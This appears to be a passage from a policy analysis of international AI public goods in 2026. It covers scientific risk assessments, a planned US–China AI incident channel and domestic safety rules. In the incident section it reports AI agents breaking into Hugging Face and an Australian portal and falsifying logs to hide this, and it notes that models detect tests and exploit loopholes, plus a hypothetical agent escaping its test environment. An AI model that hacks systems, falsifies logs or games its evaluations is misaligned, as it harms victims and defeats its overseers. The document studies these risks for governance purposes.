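The rival views disagree about whether countries want these goods, why they are scarce, and whether anyone else can supply them.

| View | Are the goods wanted? | Why is supply short? | Can others supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers are leaving a gap | Yes | Neither accepts the burden | Only in part |
| American government | Not global rules | The missing rules would do harm | American technology and supervision serve instead |
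| Chinese government | Yes, along with access to AI | A few countries keep AI to themselves | The UN and WAICO can, with Chinese help |
| Rivalry is the obstacle | Yes | Each power fears the other's gain | Not without both powers |
| No leader is needed | Yes | Less is missing than it seems | Yes, through small groups and shared learning |

The dispute over whether these public goods are wanted is mostly about rules. Washington objects to global regulation, but it agreed to an incident channel, so it evidently sees some value in warnings. A country can also want an assessment without wanting the limits that others might base on it.

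Neglect and rivalry are hard to tell apart because either can explain a missing report or an unanswered call. One test is how a government reacts when someone else offers to do the work. A neglectful government should welcome the offer, since it would benefit without any effort, while a government worried about relative gains may try to block the work or keep its rival out of it.

Whether outsiders can substitute for the United States and China depends on the public good. Outsiders can write a sound report if they can get the evidence. They can also warn one another about incidents they detect, but the developer often knows first. Common rules are the hardest to supply without the two powers, though outsiders could offer to check compliance.

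## Scientific assessment of AI risk

Two international groups of scientists published assessments of AI in 2026, one in February and one in July, without the American government's backing. A published assessment is a best-shot good, which one willing supplier can provide for everyone, so it ought to be the easiest of the three goods to obtain without a leading power. Its value depends on money, expertise, access to unreleased AI models, and whether governments use the results. So far, access has been much harder to get than money or expertise.

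### The International AI Safety Report

The older series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full report to January 2025. The British government also commissioned the second edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, houses the secretariat.

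That edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists nine secretariat staff from the institute and five from Mila, a research centre in Montreal. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. More than 100 experts contributed, compared with 75 for the interim version, the *International Scientific Report* (2024). Governments nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The writers make no policy recommendations.

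The February 2026 edition describes rapid but uneven progress. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had become less reliable because models more often detected when they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests.

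Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is consistent with their judgement, because by "loss of control" they meant situations in which nobody has a clear way of regaining control. Still, a reader in August would have wanted a more recent report.

The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed when the second came out. The second edition's list of countries and organisations that nominated advisers is consistent with this. It includes 29 countries, among them Britain, China and India, and three international organisations, but not the United States. The word "including" introduces the list, so a name could be missing, but the 32 entries already match the report's figure of "over 30 countries and international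 organisations". Three months before this February list, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) counted 30 countries, one more than the list includes.

American experts and companies continued to contribute to the report. Writers and advisers came from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and MIT, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft. China's government, by contrast, nominated an adviser, and two Tsinghua University scientists served as senior advisers, but no major Chinese developer is listed among the industry reviewers. The report survived the loss of Washington's endorsement, but losing American scientists and companies would be a much harder test.

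### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and covers more subjects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The panel summarises existing research in a yearly report that may not prescribe policy or deal with military AI. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies. Two of the members are American and two are Chinese.

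The United States let the UN General Assembly adopt the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The American delegation showed it was willing to stand alone that morning by casting the only vote against a different text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

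The American position hardened in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine explained that it objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank.

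WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists China among the countries that voted in favour, and the UN's account does not name it among those that opposed or abstained. After the vote, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", in line with Beijing's official doctrine. If the panel follows that advice, it will have less time for frontier risk.

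The founding resolution set aside no new money for the panel. It required the UN to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, but not China, which voted for the panel. This is free riding on a small scale, partly offset by the dues China pays towards the UN's ordinary running costs.

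The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United Nations panel's first report, came out on 1 July, about three months after the panel first met. Its topics range from AI science to child safety and the survival of minority languages. On frontier risk, it warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

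Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the panel included only findings that had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This standard makes the report harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it may also exclude early warnings, which usually divide experts. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where experts disagree.

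Annual reports are slow for this subject. The United Nations report cites a study which found that the length of the software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 between annual reports. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving issues and to release its next annual report in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

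The two assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the weakness of company-run safety tests. A government that reads both therefore gets more detail, but not a fully independent second opinion.

### The network of institutes

Government institutes that test AI models can produce new evidence, whereas both reports mainly summarise existing evidence. The United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member, and in February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

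Several AI safety bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names do not necessarily mean that the work has changed, and scientific assessment depends most on measurement.

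For their first joint test, the network's members used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. This let them compare methods, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model. But Meta had already published the model, so the test is little evidence of whether the network could examine one that a company had not released. The United Nations report lists the network among several forums it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

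| Supplier | Main support | American government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Britain, with Mila in Canada | Declined to back it | Nominated an adviser |
| UN panel | UN staff, Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund | Voted against appointing the members | Voted in favour |
| Network of institutes | Member governments | Founding member | Not a founding member |

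The United States has been most willing to take part in the network, where it had influence as a founder and China was not a member. The network's private exchanges are a club good, but anything it publishes is available to everyone.

### What outsiders cannot see

How much independent scientists can learn about an AI model depends on how its developer releases it. They can examine an open-weight model freely. If a model is closed but sold commercially, they can send it questions and read the answers, but the developer can change the model or end their access. They cannot study a model that a company is still testing internally unless the company gives them access.

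Independent scientists are increasingly likely to lack access to the most dangerous models. The United Nations report says that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds. Restricting these models may protect the public, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, and no outside body verifies them. Even a thorough study of every product on sale could have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

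According to the same report, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous and that good tests catch 18 of them. If developers publish every result, 82 models look safe, of which 2 (about 2 per cent) are dangerous. If developers instead withhold 9 of the 18 bad results and publish only milder tests that those models pass, 91 models look safe, of which 11 (about 12 per cent) are dangerous. Selective publication therefore makes a clean record much weaker evidence of safety, even when every published result is accurate.

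Testers may need more than access to a model's answers, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Researchers are developing methods that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but using them on a closed model requires deeper access than developers normally give outsiders. The UN panel compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies check rigorously.

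Tech Policy Press pointed out that the panel criticises companies for assessing themselves, yet bases many of its own claims about AI capabilities on evidence from those companies or people close to them. This objection is fair, but the panel had little alternative, because its mandate is to analyse existing research and it has no laboratories and no power to demand access to a model.

Much of the scientific assessment of AI risk does not require developers' cooperation. Economists can study jobs using employment records, and police forces can count AI-assisted frauds. But these methods only measure harm from models already in use. To warn governments about a model before its release, scientists need its developer to cooperate or a government that can compel the developer to do so, which for most frontier models means the United States or China.

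The United States could greatly improve the world's assessments of AI risk without joining any international body. It already reviews some frontier models before release, and it could publish summaries of the results, without the dangerous details. China could do the same for models that its companies have not published. A bilateral exchange of testing practices would improve both governments' testing, but other countries would learn nothing unless they saw the findings.

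### Do governments use the reports?

The reports have reached governments. The UN sent its report to all 193 member states before a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as the first international AI forum to seat all of them together. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the International AI Safety Report, and India planned to showcase it at its AI summit that February. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported the UN panel's warnings. Its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

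Receiving a report is weak evidence that a government used it. Stronger evidence would be a change to a law, a budget or a testing programme because of a report, but the reports were probably too recent for such changes to be visible. They may matter most to countries without their own experts, which otherwise have to rely on AI companies, the United States or China.

An assessment makes safety rules easier to agree on only if it convinces both powers of the danger. Beijing also has to know that American officials accept the assessment, so it isn't enough for them to read it in private, but Washington has publicly rejected the UN panel and withheld its support from the other report. Britain, Germany and Japan can pay for an assessment, but they cannot endorse it on America's behalf.

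### Which view the record supports

For written assessments of AI risk, the evidence favours the view that no leader is needed. The Kindleberger trap does not apply here because others stepped in. After the United States withdrew its support from the International AI Safety Report, a larger group of experts produced the next edition. The United States also opposed the UN panel, but 117 countries voted for it and a few middle-sized ones helped to fund it.

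Both arrangements are fairly fragile. One depends on a British government that is also seeking American AI investment. The other depends on voluntary donations, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in its 2027–28 session. An American campaign against the panel then would test it more than the February vote did.

The record is also evidence against simple neglect as an explanation of American conduct. A neglectful government would have let others do the work, as Washington did in August 2025. By February it was opposing work that cost it almost nothing, and its delegate spoke of technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Her words suggest rivalry with China, but she also objected on grounds of sovereignty, and the administration dislikes many UN projects unrelated to China. Washington also withheld its support from the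 International AI Safety Report, which is not a UN project and recommends no regulation. This suggests that its reluctance is not only about the UN's mandate.

Those who see a gap in the evidence about closed models are right. Countries other than the United States have the money and scientists to fill it, but no authority over the companies. The American government could obtain and share much of the missing evidence, so it can be criticized for declining to do so. It has not stopped supplying a good it once provided, however, because the gap predates its present rivalry with China and no leading power has ever filled it for the world.

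## Warning each other of AI incidents

A warning about a runaway AI agent loses most of its value within days, whereas governments can still use a scientific assessment months after it comes out. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed why a country might want such a warning. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal that held health data.

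According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A government that relied on the developer for warnings would have heard nothing until a week after the attack ended.

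A warning can also keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche on this risk from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking on purpose. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has the same concern about cyber incidents between powers that already distrust each other.

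### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the talks "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024). The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and a department of the foreign ministry led China's. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington approached the talks as specialised risk management, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been.

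The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side had staffed it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks, even as incidents became more frequent.

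Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their negotiators discussed it in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one short sentence at the end.

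*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), he named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as two of the risks under discussion before the summit.

The White House announced the dialogue and the channel on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

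### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant sentences of both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| State of the talks | Established | Agreed on, to be established |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
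| The channel | Agreed on, for "SI incidents" | Agreed on, for "AI incidents" |

The dates differ only slightly, with the American text setting a deadline and the Chinese text naming the month. The names differ mostly because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Beijing kept "AI" in its own text.

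The names could still cause trouble in an emergency. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not that capable. An official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could argue that an ordinary AI failure was not an "SI incident". A shared definition of an incident would remove that excuse, but neither text contains one.

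Both texts describe the channel as not yet established. The White House described the dialogue as already established, but wrote only that the two countries had agreed to establish a channel.

Three days later, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing was moving towards the narrower American approach, and whether a two-country mechanism was enough for the world. According to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated Beijing's preference for the United Nations but said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

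### What happened in November

Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. Each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which cited the official text. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But he said they were still setting up the channel.

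The presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The White House had not yet published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That is a promise about conduct and does not set up an incident channel.

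The promised exchange was a separate meeting. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it within their trade consultations. UDN counted the September talks as the first round, which would explain why both texts refer to the "next" exchange. On 24 November, Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. Both accounts predate the scheduled meeting, so they don't confirm that it took place.

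The channel itself was less advanced. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted in September that the White House had given no starting date. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The public record up to late November showed no operator, agreed trigger or starting date, though the two governments may have settled some of this in private.

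### How a warning would travel

A hypothetical case shows what the two governments still have to decide. Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent on a Friday evening in California. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the records system of a hospital group in Chengdu, where it is already Saturday morning. It has copied some files but has not interrupted any patient's treatment.

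The company has to tell the American government before Washington can tell Beijing. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a duty, the company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing until it is certain what happened. The September texts commit the two governments to a channel but do not address what companies must report.

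Officials in Washington then have to decide whether the case is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would probably trigger a warning, a standard the Chengdu case would meet at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington could wait until doctors in Chengdu lost access to their records.

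A low reporting threshold gives earlier warnings but also many more of them. Suppose American AI agents wander into Chinese systems 200 times a year and 10 of these cases become serious. If Washington reports every intrusion, only one message in 20 matters, and officials in Beijing may stop reading them carefully. If it reports only serious harm, all 10 messages matter, but each arrives after the damage. The two governments could instead send routine written notices for minor cases and reserve urgent calls for cases that are getting worse.

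Next, the American official needs to know whom to contact in Beijing on a Saturday. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that one of the real questions was "who sits at each end". Triolo suggested technical staff from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The US Treasury has led the talks so far, but its officials could not tell an engineer in Chengdu how to stop the agent.

The message should help that engineer, so it would have to describe which systems the agent entered, whether it is still active, how to recognise its traffic and whether the company has shut it down. Washington would need to send a first version before it had all the answers and correct it later, especially since an agent may have falsified the logs. When the agreement came out, Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what kinds of notifications the two sides would give each other.

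The details that make a warning useful can also be secret. If Washington explains how the agent got in, it reveals a weakness that American intelligence agencies might have wanted to exploit, and perhaps the existence of an unreleased model. A detailed reply from the hospital would show Americans how its defences failed. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. One solution would be to share what the other side needs to block the agent, but not how the developer built it. The public texts contain no rule about this.

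Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure. The Chengdu case might stay with technical staff unless patients were at risk. But the two governments have not said who would decide which incidents to raise with leaders, or how soon the other side must reply.

The Chengdu example is easier than some real cases because the American company knows that the agent is its own. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed first. If that happened in Chengdu, Chinese engineers would see an intruder coming from American servers and need to ask Washington about it. They couldn't do that through a channel designed only for reporting one's own incidents, so the channel should also allow each country to ask the other questions.

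Open-weight models make Bessent's phrase about each country's own models harder to apply. A criminal in a third country could download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and use it against an American bank. The developer could not see or switch off that copy, and Beijing might know nothing about the attack. Bessent's concern about groups outside government suggests that he wants to cover such cases, but requiring each country to report its own incidents would miss most of them.

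### Why silence could be dangerous

A reliable channel changes what a government infers when no message comes. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in an important network and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. They also believe that Washington would promptly report a real accident 90 per cent of the time and falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident 30 per cent of the time.

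| Out of 100 such intrusions | Message arrives | No message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Deliberate attacks | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Share that are deliberate | 12.5% | 75% | 30% |

A message reduces Chinese officials' estimate of the probability of an attack from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent, but silence raises it to 75 per cent. Without a channel, their estimate would stay at 30 per cent. A channel that everybody expects to work can therefore do harm when somebody forgets to staff it over a weekend. Regular test calls would reduce this danger.

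The message also has to be hard to fake. If Washington claimed an accident equally often whether or not it had attacked, Beijing would learn nothing from the claim. Details such as the exact time the agent entered or a working method of shutting it out are more convincing, because Chinese engineers can check them. The same details make the message useful, but some of them are what governments most want to keep secret.

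### Hotlines that worked and lines that rang unanswered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because leaders are less likely to misunderstand a written message than a hurried conversation through interpreters.

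The line was useful for reassurance. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have feared that the United States was joining the war.

The 1963 hotline agreement let American and Soviet leaders decide when to send a message. Eight years later, in 1971, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The AI channel between the United States and China is meant from the start for reporting incidents, so it needs agreed criteria for sending a message sooner than the hotline did.

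The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is closer to what AI officials would do from day to day. American and Soviet warships had been passing dangerously close to one another and pointing weapons at each other. The agreement specified what captains had to avoid and required advance notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. These reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when relations were very bad.

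An AI version could have engineers from both countries review the past year's incidents, including harmless ones. They would learn, before an emergency, whom to call and whose account to trust. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in AI Safety in China proposed a way to communicate about incidents, joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios, and talks on terminology.

Communication lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy for President Joe Biden, complained in 2021 that crisis lines to Beijing rang for hours in empty rooms. The two militaries signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April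 2024. During that break, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon said China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

These failures were political. The equipment worked, but Beijing withdrew military contact to show displeasure, and did so when relations were worst. If Geopolitechs is right that China also saw the earlier AI talks mainly as a way to steady relations, Beijing might suspend the new talks over Taiwan or chips. The incident channel could survive such a suspension if the two governments keep it separate from the talks. InfoCom noted that the September agreement lists the two as separate provisions, which gives officials grounds for keeping them apart.

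The weakness on the American side is a lack of continuity. The Geneva channel lapsed after an election, and its replacement depends on a treasury secretary and on trade talks whose tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A permanent office with technical staff would be less exposed to a change of president or a dispute over tariffs.

The recent military record is better. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The maritime talks in Shanghai later that month also went ahead despite the new chip rule. Officials on both sides can evidently maintain narrow, practical contact during an economic dispute, though a crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test.

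### Is this all the relationship can bear?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. On this view, neither country could accept the further steps that critics want.

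Chan accepts that a treaty like those on arms control is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he thinks Trump is willing to hold these talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, the talks may become harder to continue as China progresses, which would support the idea that a leading power cooperates less as its lead narrows. McGuire's point suggests that a narrowing lead could also make China less willing to cooperate, because a country that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits now.

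McGuire is probably right about large agreements, but his argument does not explain why the channel lacks a telephone number. Neither side would have to give up any advantage in AI to name an office, agree on a first threshold and run a test call. The two militaries already do comparable things. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each side sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation.

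The American government cannot warn Beijing about accidents that American companies have not reported to it. Requiring those reports is harder because Trump is reluctant to regulate the companies. But a duty to report is much lighter than a licence or a limit on training, so he might accept it as a careful way to manage a dangerous technology. If he does not, his reluctance to regulate at home will be the main limit on American warnings, and better relations with China would not remove it.

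### What other countries get

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the agent in its data portal. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and China's premier, Li Qiang, later agreed, after the APEC summit, to set up an AI dialogue on safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. But the agent came from an American company, so a line to Beijing would not have helped with that incident.

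If every country had to arrange its own warning lines, the number would grow quickly. APEC's 21 members would need 210 lines to connect every pair (21 × 20 / 2), but only 21 if each reported to a shared centre that passed warnings on. The centre would also help small countries, which have little to offer Washington or Beijing in exchange for a warning.

Governments set up a similar warning system after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify any state that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China both joined the convention, whose members each name a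 contact point that is always available.

The convention also offers a way to deal with secrets, because it lets governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI convention could likewise leave out military systems and still cover commercial agents such as those that broke into Hugging Face. But a shared centre would hold sensitive reports from many governments, so each would worry about leaks. Beijing's preference for the United Nations fits this model better than Washington's does, but Guo's answer in September did not include a plan for one.

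Countries outside the channel would still gain if it stopped an accident from turning into a conflict between the United States and China. Japan or Vietnam would suffer badly in such a conflict, and nobody could exclude them from the benefit of avoiding it. So the two governments can provide a global public good, a lower risk of war by mistake, while sharing warnings only with each other. By late November they had provided neither the warnings nor the lower risk, but they had agreed to try. Other countries lack a warning service that they have come to need, but Washington did not take it away, because no leading power had supplied AI warnings to the world before.

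## Common safety rules

Sending Beijing a warning would barely affect American developers, but a common safety rule would change how they build and release their systems. As of late November 2026, neither government had publicly proposed specific rules to bind frontier developers in both countries. The September texts on the US–China AI dialogue, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Washington opposes global rules. Beijing favours a shared safety framework but has described it too generally for developers to know what they would have to do.

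Each country does ask something of its own developers, and a common rule would probably have to grow out of those requirements.

### What each country requires at home

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit, it includes promises of internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for breaking it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, adds that the companies agreed to find and fix safety problems but did not commit to notifying regulators or meeting any reporting deadline. No federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress.

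The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest must publish a safety plan and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents from January 2027. Neither state requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so these duties may not last.

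China does require permission in some cases. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the assessment is mostly about content. The national standard behind it lists 31 kinds of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent in internal testing.

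China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to addressing frontier risk. A national standards committee published it in September 2024, and a revised version a year later gave more attention to loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help make weapons of mass destruction. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Delo reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has since called for safety testing, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control.

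| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Binding in California: publish a summary of risk assessments. Voluntary: the accord's controls and audits | Binding: security assessment of public services, mostly of content. Guidance: the framework's advice on frontier risks |
| Incident reports | Binding in California, and in New York from 2027 | Binding under general cybersecurity rules, which were not written for AI agents |
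| Human control | Companies describe their own safeguards | Guidance only |
| Permission to release | Not required | Required for many public services |

The two countries' rules overlap least on testing, although the table makes them look most alike there. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese politics but will help a user break into a bank might pass the Chinese assessment. One that discusses politics freely but refuses to help with the break-in could not be registered in China, though it might satisfy its developer's published plan in California. A common rule on testing would have to name the dangers to test for, and the two governments would agree more easily on attacks on hospitals than on speech.

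Incident reporting offers more to build on, because both countries already have some legal duties with deadlines. California's reporting duty has gaps, though. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so an agent that copied a foreign hospital's files without hurting anybody might fall outside the definition. The report would also go to a state office, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to. The two countries could close such gaps by each passing a national law with the same trigger and deadline. That would give them a common rule without a treaty or an international regulator, which Trump objects to.

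Somebody would still have to enforce common safety rules. According to Delo, the main American testing agency, a centre in the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, although the Stanford AI Index counted 59 notable American models last year and only one from Britain. China has more legal power over its companies but splits the work among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs.

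These weaknesses make American commitments less credible to China. If Chinese officials doubt that the Commerce Department can tell whether an American company has tested its model properly, they will give little weight to an American promise to require testing, even if it is sincere.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In the Chinese account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

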